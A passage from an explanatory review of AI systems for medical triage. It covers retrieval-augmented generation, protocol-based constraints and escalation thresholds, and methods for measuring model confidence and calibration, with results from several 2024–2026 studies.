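Retrieval did much better in a Hong Kong emergency department. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) describes a system that draws on the territory's triage guidelines and 3,000 past triage records from one hospital. The model, DeepSeek-V3, summarises the nurse's note and picks up to two relevant guideline sections. It then predicts which specialty will treat the patient, and the software uses that prediction and the patient's age group to find similar past cases. The model produces three provisional triage levels, one each from its own risk assessment, the guidelines and the past cases, and reconciles them.

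The test used 236 real triage notes. Two experienced nurses set the correct level on a five-point scale, seeing only what was available at triage, and a third settled disagreements. Wong and Wong compared four versions of the system: no retrieval, guidelines only, past cases only, and both. Using both worked best, followed by cases only and then guidelines only. Guidelines helped most with critical patients, while past cases helped most in the middle of the scale, where written rules leave more to judgment.

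To count mis-triage, they grouped the five levels into three bands: immediate, urgent and non-urgent.

| Result | No retrieval | Guidelines and past cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact level correct | 54.2% | 80.2% |
| Agreement (quadratic-weighted kappa) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Over-triage | 28.8% | 12.7% |
| Under-triage | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Immediate patients placed in the immediate band | 46 of 46 | 43 of 46 |

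The two nurses agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.89, so the full system agreed with their consensus about as well as they agreed with each other. The full system also more than halved over-triage. Under-triage fell from four patients to three, which could easily be chance. Without retrieval, the model put four urgent patients in the non-urgent band, where the typical wait is about four hours. With retrieval, it put three immediate patients in the urgent band, where the wait is about half an hour. Those three errors may have done little harm, because both versions gave an immediate level to all 13 patients whose illness proved life-threatening.

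Follow-up records provided a check that didn't rely on nurses' opinions. Of 130 patients who turned out to need admission or substantial treatment, the full system placed 124 in the top two bands, the model without retrieval placed 122, and the nurses who originally saw them placed 117. Here too, retrieval helped mainly by reducing false alarms.

The contrast with Kim and colleagues' results makes sense because DeepSeek-V3 could not have learned this hospital's past cases in pretraining, and the system searched a small, local collection chosen for the task. Some of the gain may be agreement with local habit, since nurses at the same hospital had assigned the levels in the past cases. The test was retrospective and covered one hospital, so the system's effect on waiting times and patients is unknown.

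### Missing history and biased judgment

The pipeline has no step for asking the patient questions. If the woman with the headache doesn't mention that she has just given birth, the search will return sound guidance on migraine. The advice to rest in a dark room will then be wrong, even though every sentence of the reply may match its citation. This may be why, in Jia and colleagues' triage test, OpenEvidence missed emergencies only when the prompt left out test results.

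Retrieval can supply a guideline that a severe headache after birth needs urgent assessment, but the model must still judge whether a particular woman's headache is severe. If she adds that her husband thinks she is just short of sleep, his opinion is in the prompt alongside the guideline and could affect that judgment. Such remarks had no detectable effect on OpenEvidence, so a tool with retrieval can resist them. But OpenEvidence differs from ChatGPT Health in too many ways for this result to show that retrieval was the reason.

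Bias can also affect which passages a system retrieves. Ji, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, changed only the race or gender in medical questions and compared the passages retrieved. The overlap, measured as shared passages divided by all the different passages retrieved, was between 61% and 76%. If each version of a question retrieves 15 passages, two versions share about 11 to 13. Taking the most common answer across several versions of the question cut the accuracy gap between groups from 13 points to 7 for one model on one benchmark. Most of the multiple-choice scores were below the level expected from guessing among four options, so the study is better evidence that retrieval can vary with race or gender than of how much this matters in a good system.

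Records of past cases can reflect bias in how patients were treated. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026), a study of opioid prescribing by language models, cites a meta-analysis of pain treatment in emergency departments, which found that Black patients were almost 40% less likely than White patients to receive any painkiller. A system that retrieved such records as examples of how to treat pain would give the model that disparity as a precedent.

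### Specialised tools or general models

Two large comparisons published in 2026 reached different conclusions about whether general chatbots or tools built around medical sources are better for doctors. In *Nature Medicine*, Vishwanath, Oermann and colleagues compared the medical tools OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* gives the scores on 500 questions from MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, and 500 from HealthBench, which measures agreement with expert clinicians.

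| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude and OpenEvidence were only three questions apart. The gaps on HealthBench were much larger, but a panel of three AI models marked the answers. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that peer reviewers also objected that general models may have been trained on the benchmarks' answers. The team responded by adding 100 real questions from physicians, and 12 clinicians judged the answers blind. The general models did better again, and the specialised tools did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search.

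Both companies rejected the findings. UpToDate said that others could not reproduce the test on real questions, of which the team had released only samples. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest, because they had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests under the journal's rules.

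Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that physicians rated OpenEvidence's answers as more accurate than those of three other systems. They sampled questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June 2026 and showed physicians in the matching specialty two answers side by side, without naming the systems. The main measure was win difference, the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude Opus 4.8 −1.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, at +38.8.

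| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Real questions | 100, from an institution's ChatGPT service | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Judges | 12 clinicians at one institution | 149 physicians in 36 states |
| Method | Score each answer separately | Choose between two answers |
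| Ahead on real questions | General models | OpenEvidence |

Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. But OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, and only 1.2% of the 12,000 it emailed completed the evaluation. The questions came from its own users, who may tend to ask it the kind of question it handles well. Its lead in accuracy was still clear among physicians who didn't have an account (+22.6), but smaller than among those who did (+33.8).

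Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and in the few where its answer was longer, physicians rated it about as accurate as its rivals. The physicians chose the answer that seemed more accurate, without a reference answer to check against, and agreed with one another only modestly.

Newer general models can't explain the disagreement, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of OpenEvidence in one study and behind it in the other. OpenEvidence may have changed between the studies. The choice of questions can't fully explain it either. Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence still led on accuracy, though by a smaller margin (+14.1). The method of judging is a more likely cause. When Feng and colleagues had AI models repeat the physicians' task, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the models' rankings often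 differed from the physicians'. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians on which system was best, so their use in the *Nature Medicine* study may not explain the disagreement.

The clinical tools tend to do better in other evaluations, including the Stanford consultation benchmark. A narrower tool can also match a broad one. *Grounded in Consensus, In Step With Emerging Science* (2026) describes a long COVID chatbot that GPT-4o, the only judge, scored 4.31 out of 5 on 50 questions, against 4.27 for OpenEvidence.

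None of these comparisons isolates the effect of retrieval. Feng and colleagues gave all three general models web search, so their study compared one way of retrieving with another, and the products also differ in their underlying models and instructions. Kim and colleagues tested the same model with and without passages, which gives a better indication of what retrieval contributes. Adam Rodman, a physician, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up drug doses and a general model to get a second opinion on difficult cases.

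## Constraining the model with triage protocols and escalation rules

Retrieval gives the model a guideline but leaves the decision to it. A protocol constraint is a fixed rule or procedure that limits what the model may ask, conclude or recommend. Nurses on telephone triage lines already work this way. They pick the protocol for the caller's complaint and ask its questions, starting with the most urgent, until the caller answers yes to one.

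### Four kinds of constraint

| Constraint | Where it acts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required questions | Before any advice | No advice about a headache until the patient has said how suddenly it began |
| Red-flag rule | Over the model's answer | Chest pain with sweating always produces advice to call an ambulance, whatever the model wrote |
| Decision tree | In place of the model's judgment | The model answers yes-or-no questions about the patient, and software reads the urgency off the tree |
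| Limit on outputs | On the final answer | The model must choose one of four levels and may not name a dose |

Requiring a model to ask questions helps only if the questions are good. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. It also cites a randomised study of 13,917 people in which a systematic symptom interview before any diagnosis worked better than a user-led conversation.

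A red-flag rule works only if its trigger is reliable, and ChatGPT Health's crisis banner appeared erratically. Limiting a model to a fixed set of outputs prevents strange answers, but the model can still choose the wrong one. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026), a model restricted to ten actions, from watchful waiting to calling an ambulance, still under-triaged patients with red-flag symptoms.

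### An asthma case, step by step

Suppose a 29-year-old woman with asthma writes that she has been wheezing since last night. She has used her rescue inhaler four times, but the wheeze keeps coming back. Her sister thinks it is only the pollen. The rules below are invented, but their design resembles that of systems researchers have tested.

The software first makes the model ask whatever the asthma protocol requires and the message leaves out. Can she finish a sentence without stopping for breath? Are her lips blue or grey? She replies that she can talk normally and her lips look fine. The model then fills in a form:

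| Finding | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Too breathless to finish a sentence | No |
| Blue or grey lips | No |
| Wheeze returns after repeated use of the rescue inhaler | Yes |
| Wheeze present, relieved by the inhaler | No |

A fixed rule checks the findings on the form in order and stops at the first yes. A yes to either of the first two means calling an ambulance. A yes to the third means going to the emergency department now, so the rule never reaches the fourth, which would mean seeing a doctor within 24 hours. The model may word the reply, but it can't change the level of urgency.

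ChatGPT Health counted being able to speak in full sentences as a good sign in its asthma case. Here, its only effect is to rule out the ambulance. The form has no field for the sister's opinion, so her opinion can do harm only if it changes how the model fills in one of the findings.

### The escalation threshold

Whoever writes such rules has to choose how much risk justifies sending someone to hospital. The earlier example, with a missed emergency twenty times as bad as a needless trip, gave a threshold of just under 5%. The same comparison works for any costs. Write *Co* for the cost of a needless escalation, *Cu* for that of a missed emergency and *p* for the probability of an emergency. Sending the patient has the lower expected cost when

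*p* × *Cu* > (1 − *p*) × *Co*

which rearranges to

*p* > *Co* / (*Co* + *Cu*)

If *Cu* is fifty times *Co*, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Among people exactly at that threshold, the service sends 50 needlessly for each emergency it catches.

*Cu* should count only the harm that prompt care would prevent, so a grave illness has a low *Cu* if a day's delay changes nothing. *Co* can vary. If a needless visit does twice as much harm when the department is full, the threshold rises to 1/26, or nearly 4%.

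By the same formula, a new red flag, even for a frightening symptom, should join the list only if more than 2% of the people who would trigger it and no existing rule have an emergency.

### Excluding the dangerous alternatives

A threshold this low changes what a model needs to be confident about. Sivanathan and colleagues argue that what matters in triage is confidence that dangerous alternatives have been sufficiently excluded, not confidence in the most likely diagnosis.

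Suppose a model gives a patient with a headache a 90% chance of tension headache and a 7% chance of migraine. The remaining 3% covers three emergencies, bleeding around the brain (2%) and two others (0.5% each). That 3% is above the 2% threshold, so the patient should go to hospital, even though a test of diagnostic accuracy would reward the answer "tension headache". If the model first asks how the pain began, and the patient says it built up over several hours, the chance of bleeding might fall to 0.2%. The total risk of an emergency would then be about 1.2%, and staying at home would be reasonable, although the most likely diagnosis would not have changed.

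Nobody can exclude every danger over the phone, so a model that tried would send everyone in. Sivanathan and colleagues accept that indiscriminate referral is also a failure. The threshold offers a stopping point, but only if the model's probabilities are trustworthy. A protocol avoids the need for probabilities by asking questions about danger signs first, so that a patient is told to stay at home only after answering no to each of them. The paper argues for this principle but doesn't test whether systems built on it are safer.

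### Prompts and worked examples

The least restrictive way to impose a procedure on a model is to describe it in the prompt. *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026) tested two prompts based on theories of how experts decide under uncertainty. One told the model to find a matching typical case, recall the usual decision, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. The other told it to form an interpretation, look for details that didn't fit, and revise. The study tested ten OpenAI models on 45 real patient descriptions, ten times each.

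| Result | Plain prompt | Typical-case prompt | Interpretation prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 63.3% | 67.6% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy when self-care was right | 13.4% | 29.8% | 24.6% |

Most of the gain came from sending fewer people to a doctor unnecessarily, which is useful because 88% of all errors were over-triage. The gain did not extend to GPT-5.2, the newest model tested, which almost never recommended self-care under any prompt. The effect on safety is unknown because the set contained only two emergencies. The models recognised both every time with the plain prompt, but missed an emergency in six of 400 answers with the other two prompts.

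Developers can also put solved cases in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had six models sort 300 messages from a medical website into self-care, routine visit, urgent review within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency. Their main measure was macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the four labels equal weight, however rare it is. The models averaged 0.351 with no examples, 0.356 with four and 0.406 with twelve. Four of the six models scored lower with four examples than with none, one of them only slightly.

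The best result was 0.475, from Claude Haiku 4.5 with twelve examples. It labelled 17 of the 26 emergencies correctly and put the other nine in "urgent review". These errors fell at the boundary between "now" and "in a day or two", where doctors often disagree. When two models agreed on "urgent review", they were right only about a quarter of the time. The two researchers set the reference labels themselves, without a clinician, and the models were mostly small, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the best current systems perform.

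Examples can also make a model more cautious overall. *LLMs Near Physician Diagnosis but Lag in Triage* (2025), a summary of a study of eight older models, reports that adding 47 solved cases to the prompt made triage more accurate and reduced under-triage, but increased over-triage.

### Fixed rules compared with the model's own judgment

There are few direct comparisons. Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) report the largest gap in *ALLMTS*. They built a system around 314 commercial guidelines that telephone nurses use. The model picks a guideline and answers its questions from the nurse's note, and the first yes determines the recommendation. They tested the system on 566 invented cases with 14 possible recommendations, using GPT-5.2 throughout.

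| Method | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Model reads the chosen guideline and decides | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Model answers the questions, fixed rule decides | 95% | 4% | 2% |

The test heavily favours the system. The publisher of the guidelines wrote the cases, each to test one question in one guideline, and the researchers' company develops software with that publisher. When used alone, the model also had to guess the publisher's boundaries between 14 categories. With five broader categories, it was right 67% of the time.

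On two outside sets of short vignettes, the full system's accuracy fell to 41% and 58%. Clinicians judged that those vignettes lacked the detail the guidelines require, so a nurse would have had to ask follow-up questions. The system can't ask questions, and it treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent.

Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, used real messages. Their organisation, Noora Health, runs a WhatsApp service where nurses answer more than 50,000 medical queries a month and a model flags possible emergencies for them. The original version gave the model a plain list of danger signs. Clinicians then wrote 231 rules that take context into account. For example, burning urination in pregnancy counts as an emergency only with a fever. The table gives results on 427 messages, with counts calculated from the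 published rates.

| Method | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model with a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| Model with the clinicians' rules in its prompt | 123 | 87 |
| Model extracts symptoms, fixed rules decide | 119 | 73 |

Compared with the original, the fixed rules caught 36 more emergencies and raised 29 more false alarms, an excellent tradeoff under almost any weighting of missed emergencies against false alarms. But the model did about as well when it read the rules and made the final decision itself. In both studies, most of the improvement came from giving the model the right protocol. Taking the final decision away from the model added five percentage points in one study and made no measurable difference in the other.

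The stronger argument for fixed rules is that people can inspect and repair them. Noora Health's clinicians can see whether an error came from the translation, the extracted symptoms, the patient's context or a missing rule, and they have added 48 rules since the system went live in June 2026. Jagga and colleagues say clinicians can add rules without an expensive re-evaluation. A new rule can't affect the extraction, but it can add false alarms, so some checking still seems wise.

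When the paper was written, the system had handled 152,421 queries and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as needless and did not report more missed emergencies than before. But in the test set, clinicians judged 38% of flags to be false alarms. The live messages may have been easier, but busy nurses probably also left some false alarms unmarked. There are no results on patients' health yet, though the organisation plans a randomised trial of the whole service.

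*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence for why separating the two jobs might help. The researchers showed six models nurse-patient conversations a portion at a time. The models' triage levels hardly improved after the first four turns, in which the patient states the main problem. On 50 conversations where models and clinicians could choose when to decide, the best model's agreement with the reference (quadratic-weighted kappa) was 0.295, while three clinicians scored between 0.89 and 0.94. Yet two of the models could pick out red flags from the later turns, and found more of them in urgent cases. This suggests that models can identify findings but fail to use them when assigning a triage level. The evidence that they can identify findings is weaker, because the researchers counted the red flags that both models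 named and did not compare them with a clinician's list.

Red-flag rules that override an otherwise unconstrained model are probably the easiest constraint to add to a consumer chatbot, but they have the least evidence. None of these studies measured the effect of such a rule by itself.

### False alarms and crowding

If a protocol escalates whenever the model answers yes to any emergency question, adding questions increases false alarms, even when each question looks nearly perfect tested alone. Suppose a protocol has 20 such questions, and the model wrongly answers yes to each of them for 1% of patients who don't have an emergency. If these errors are independent, the protocol sends 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of those patients to hospital.

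Noora Health's 17.8% rate of needless flags amounts to about 5,000 messages, each of which took a nurse's attention. In a service that advises patients directly, the same errors would lead to needless hospital trips and add to crowding. Staff who see too many false alarms may also start to discount the true ones.

### Missing rules and wrong findings

A protocol covers only what its writers thought of. One pregnant woman told Noora Health's service that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule applied only to women enrolled as high-risk, and she was not. Another woman wrote that she had completed nine months and the date for her operation had passed. The vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy, so no rule could match. In Janiszewski and colleagues' test, nine of the 566 cases reached the end of a guideline without a single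 "yes" answer. A system should pass such cases to a person, because the lack of a matching rule does not mean that the patient can safely stay at home.

A correct rule can also produce wrong advice if the model records the wrong finding. When a woman asked what to do if a scan shows swelling on an unborn baby's lungs, Noora Health's model recorded that the woman herself had difficulty breathing, so the rule classified her case as an emergency. Understating a symptom is more dangerous. If the woman with asthma had written that her inhaler "helps for a bit", a model might have recorded the wheeze as relieved, and the advice under the rule would have been to see a doctor within 24 hours.

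*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026) assessed 50 high-risk answers about breathing problems from each model. ChatGPT-5.5 recognised every warning sign in 88% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 78% and Grok 4.1 in 68%. A rule that escalates on a single sign would fail less often than these figures imply. Correctly formatted output can still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), a general test of 21 models, every model produced validly formatted output more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right.

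High accuracy in following a protocol can hide errors in the patient's answers or in the choice of protocol. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that a system using 100 American Medical Association flowcharts navigated them correctly 99.1% of the time in simulated conversations. This shows that the system can follow a flowchart, which is valuable, but not that real patients would give it the right answers or that the flowchart suited their problem.

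### Answer formats that distort a sound judgment

Restricting a model's output can itself cause errors, as in the asthma case that three models under-triaged only when Fraile Navarro and colleagues made them answer with a letter. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, looked for the cause inside three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to tell emergencies from other cases using only the model's internal activity. The classifier separated the two almost perfectly while the model was processing the patient's description, whichever format the prompt required, but did worse just before the model produced a letter. The information about urgency was therefore available in both formats, and the difference in answers seems to arise when the model selects one.

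Free text raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest of the three models and lowered it by 10 and 7 points in the other two. Developers therefore have to test their own model in the format they plan to use.

Work outside medicine suggests a partial remedy. *The Format Tax* (2026) found that requiring structured output made most open models less accurate, but letting them reason freely before filling in the structure recovered most of the loss. Recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that software that blocks invalid output can improve results, provided the prompt asks for the format the software enforces.

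With a decision tree, the model doesn't have to choose an urgency level, but it must still answer each question "yes" or "no." If a question asks about the patient's lips and she hasn't mentioned them, neither answer is correct, and recording "no" adds a reassuring finding she never reported. Allowing "unknown" as an answer would let the software ask her or call in a nurse. Janiszewski and colleagues are building a version that does this, but have not yet evaluated it.

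## Measuring how sure a model is

Software that can record "unknown" or hand a case to a nurse needs a signal for when to do so. One possible signal is a confidence value, a number meant to show how likely an answer is to be right. Developers can get this number in four main ways.

| Method | Cost | Errors it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the model for a percentage | One short extra reply | Errors the model states as confidently as its right answers |
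| Read token probabilities | Almost nothing, but needs access to the model's internal numbers | Wrong answers that the model finds easy to write |
| Repeat the question and compare meanings | Typically five to 20 answers, plus the comparisons | Errors the model repeats every time |
| Ask different models | One answer from each model | Errors the models share |

### Asking for a percentage

The software shows the model its own answer and asks how certain it is, from 0 to 100. This works with any model, and patients and doctors can understand the result. But the model produces the number in the same way as any other text, so nothing forces it to match how often the model is right. The wording of the request can also distort the score. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to rate the "uncertainty" of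 an answer on a scale where 100 meant certain, so a model that took the word literally would have given its highest scores to the answers it was least sure of.

### Reading token probabilities

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token before picking one. Software can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into one measure of how sure the model is. Some companies don't release these probabilities. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, could not get them for GPT-5.

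The combined figure can also mislead. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, describe a wrong diagnosis of anticholinergic toxicity, a kind of drug poisoning. The model was very unsure of the first of the name's five tokens, "Ant", but the rest were easy to predict once that token was in place, so the average probability was still 0.754.

If the first token of a five-token name has a probability of 0.10 and the other four have 0.95 each, the average is 0.78, but the product, which is the model's probability of writing that exact name, is only 0.08. The product can also mislead, because a model that strongly favours a diagnosis of heart attack may divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", making each look doubtful.

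### Repeating the question

Comparing meanings instead of words avoids this problem. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, have the model answer the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Another model then checks whether pairs of answers imply each other, and the software groups those that do. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, then in the simplest version of the method:

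semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

One of their example questions is about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, but the model sometimes named a different mutation, G12D. Suppose six answers out of ten name G12C, in various wordings, and four name G12D. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

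Semantic entropy rated a right answer as more certain than a wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that ignored meaning. These figures are averages over six models, all now old, and over questions on trivia, life sciences and mathematics. The method takes a lot of computation because ten answers can need up to 45 comparisons, and *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the same quantity with less. The method also depends on the answers varying when the model lacks knowledge, but *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little even when they are unsure.

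### Errors the model repeats every time

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be if the model had given the right answer ten times. Farquhar acknowledged this in the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the method: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 58% of the time, little better than chance.

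*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) measured how common such errors are in medicine by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each exam question eight times.

| Question set | All eight answers agreed | Wrong when all eight agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

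A stronger model would probably make fewer of these errors, but measuring agreement would not detect the rest. Ren and colleagues suggest that the training text is one cause. When a patient reports only a fever, a model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common in that text. This agreement is weak evidence that the patient has flu.

To test a unanimous answer, Wang and colleagues had the system search for evidence against it and then answer eight more times. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases where the original was wrong, depending on the question set, and in 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. On MedQA, where 100 unanimous answers were wrong and 646 were right, those rates would flag 14 to 26 wrong answers along with 21 to 36 right ones. A changed answer is therefore a useful warning, but the check misses most unanimous errors. It took a median of 114 seconds,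 compared with 72 for producing the original answers.

### Asking different models

One model may avoid a mistake that another always makes, so comparing their answers may reveal errors. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 135 triage decisions with four possible actions: ask for more information, recommend self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment, or recommend urgent care. GPT-5.6 Luna was right 75 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 81 times, and the two agreed on 110 decisions. They can't both have been right more than 75 times, so at least 35 of their shared answers were wrong. When the two agreed, they were therefore right at most 68% of the time, compared with 60% for Sol across all decisions.

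Luna and Sol both come from OpenAI. Sol and DeepSeek Flash, which come from different companies, agreed on 92 decisions, of which at least 15 were wrong by the same reasoning. Less similar models may share fewer errors, but these minimum figures can't establish that. Adding models also doesn't help much with a weakness they all have. For example, all five usually failed to ask for missing information.

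### Calibration and discrimination

The standard measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence, often ten groups each covering ten percentage points. For each group they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

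Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 20 percentage points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. If the model also gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and 60 are right, the gap in that group is zero and the overall ECE falls to 0.10.

Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. The 79% for semantic entropy is an AUROC of 0.79.

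A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Each of the three invented models below gets 70 of 100 answers right.

| Confidence in the 70 right answers | Confidence in the 30 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.28 | 1 |

The model that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help a doctor choose which answers to check. The model that states 99% or 95% is badly overconfident. Its mistakes are all among the answers it gives 95%, however, so withholding every answer below 97% would remove them.

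### Stated confidence in medical tests

Ferreira and Rosa found in their review that only a minority of healthcare studies reported calibration. In one of the larger recent tests, Boie and colleagues used 100 exam questions from each of 20 specialties. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.060, followed by GPT-5 at 0.063. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude but less well calibrated (0.094), and GPT-4o had the highest error (0.127). Averaged over the models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of a few percentage points by chance, so the low figures overstate how poorly calibrated the models are.

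In *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from five open models, which they tested on Arabic exam questions and machine translations of them into English. Stated confidence correlated negatively with accuracy in both languages (−0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English), which they interpret as higher-confidence answers being less accurate on average. The paper does not specify whether each data point is a model or a group of answers. If each is a model, the correlation means that the weaker models stated higher confidence, and a correlation of this size among five models could easily be due to chance. Either way, a user could not safely pick a model by how confident it sounds.

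### Image tasks: sampling compared with stated confidence

Several detailed comparisons used questions about medical images, such as X-rays and scans, so their results may not hold for written advice. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models. Sampling each model's answer 20 times and measuring how often the answers agreed gave better-calibrated confidence overall than asking the model to state its confidence as a number. With sampling, all eight models were still overconfident by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models were not consistently better.

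Sampling did not always separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. On open-ended image questions, sampling had an AUROC of 0.76 for InternVL3-8B, compared with 0.61 for stated confidence. For Qwen3-VL-8B, sampling had an AUROC of 0.64 and stated confidence had 0.71.

Byun and colleagues also tried recalibration, which adjusts a model's confidence to match its past accuracy. For example, if only 70% of the answers a model gave with 90% confidence were right, the software shows 70% instead. Platt scaling, one such method, cut the average ECE of stated confidence on open-ended image questions from 0.419 to 0.042 for the mid-sized models. It left the AUROC unchanged because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Recalibration takes little computation and makes the stated confidence more accurate, but it can't show which of two answers at 90% is wrong.

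*Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same conflict between the two measures in another image test. A method that prompts the model several times with different degrees of caution had an ECE of 0.050 but an AUROC of 0.693, because it kept most confidence values close to the model's average accuracy. The paper's own method, which trains the model to state better confidence values, had an ECE of 0.184 and an AUROC of 0.926. The trained model would be more useful for deciding which image readings a doctor should check, despite its larger calibration error. On the hardest of the three image sets, no method did better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

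### Confidence when information is missing

Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 medical exam questions, then replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%.

GPT-5's average stated confidence fell from 81% on the original questions to 69% on the altered ones, while GPT-4o's fell only from 91% to 86%. As a result, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer with at least 80% confidence on 19% of the altered questions, and GPT-4o did so on 43%. In some models, token probabilities were lower than stated confidence but still too high. Mistral-7B's stated confidence averaged 99.8% and its token probability averaged 65.7%, but it picked the correct option only 24% of the time.

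The test is somewhat unfair, because the questions still contained enough information to identify the right answer. A model might reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false and choose the closest remaining option. Offering "none of the above" instead would have made the test fairer.

Ren and colleagues compared 27 ways of measuring confidence by giving GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1 between 1% and 100% of the information in each patient's case. As GPT-4.1 received more information, the confidence it stated directly rose almost in step with its accuracy, with correlations of 0.98 or 0.99 on all three sets of cases. Another measure, the share of GPT-4.1's repeated answers that agreed, had a correlation with accuracy of 0.83 on cases adapted from exams, but only 0.11 and 0.36 on the two sets of doctor-patient conversations.

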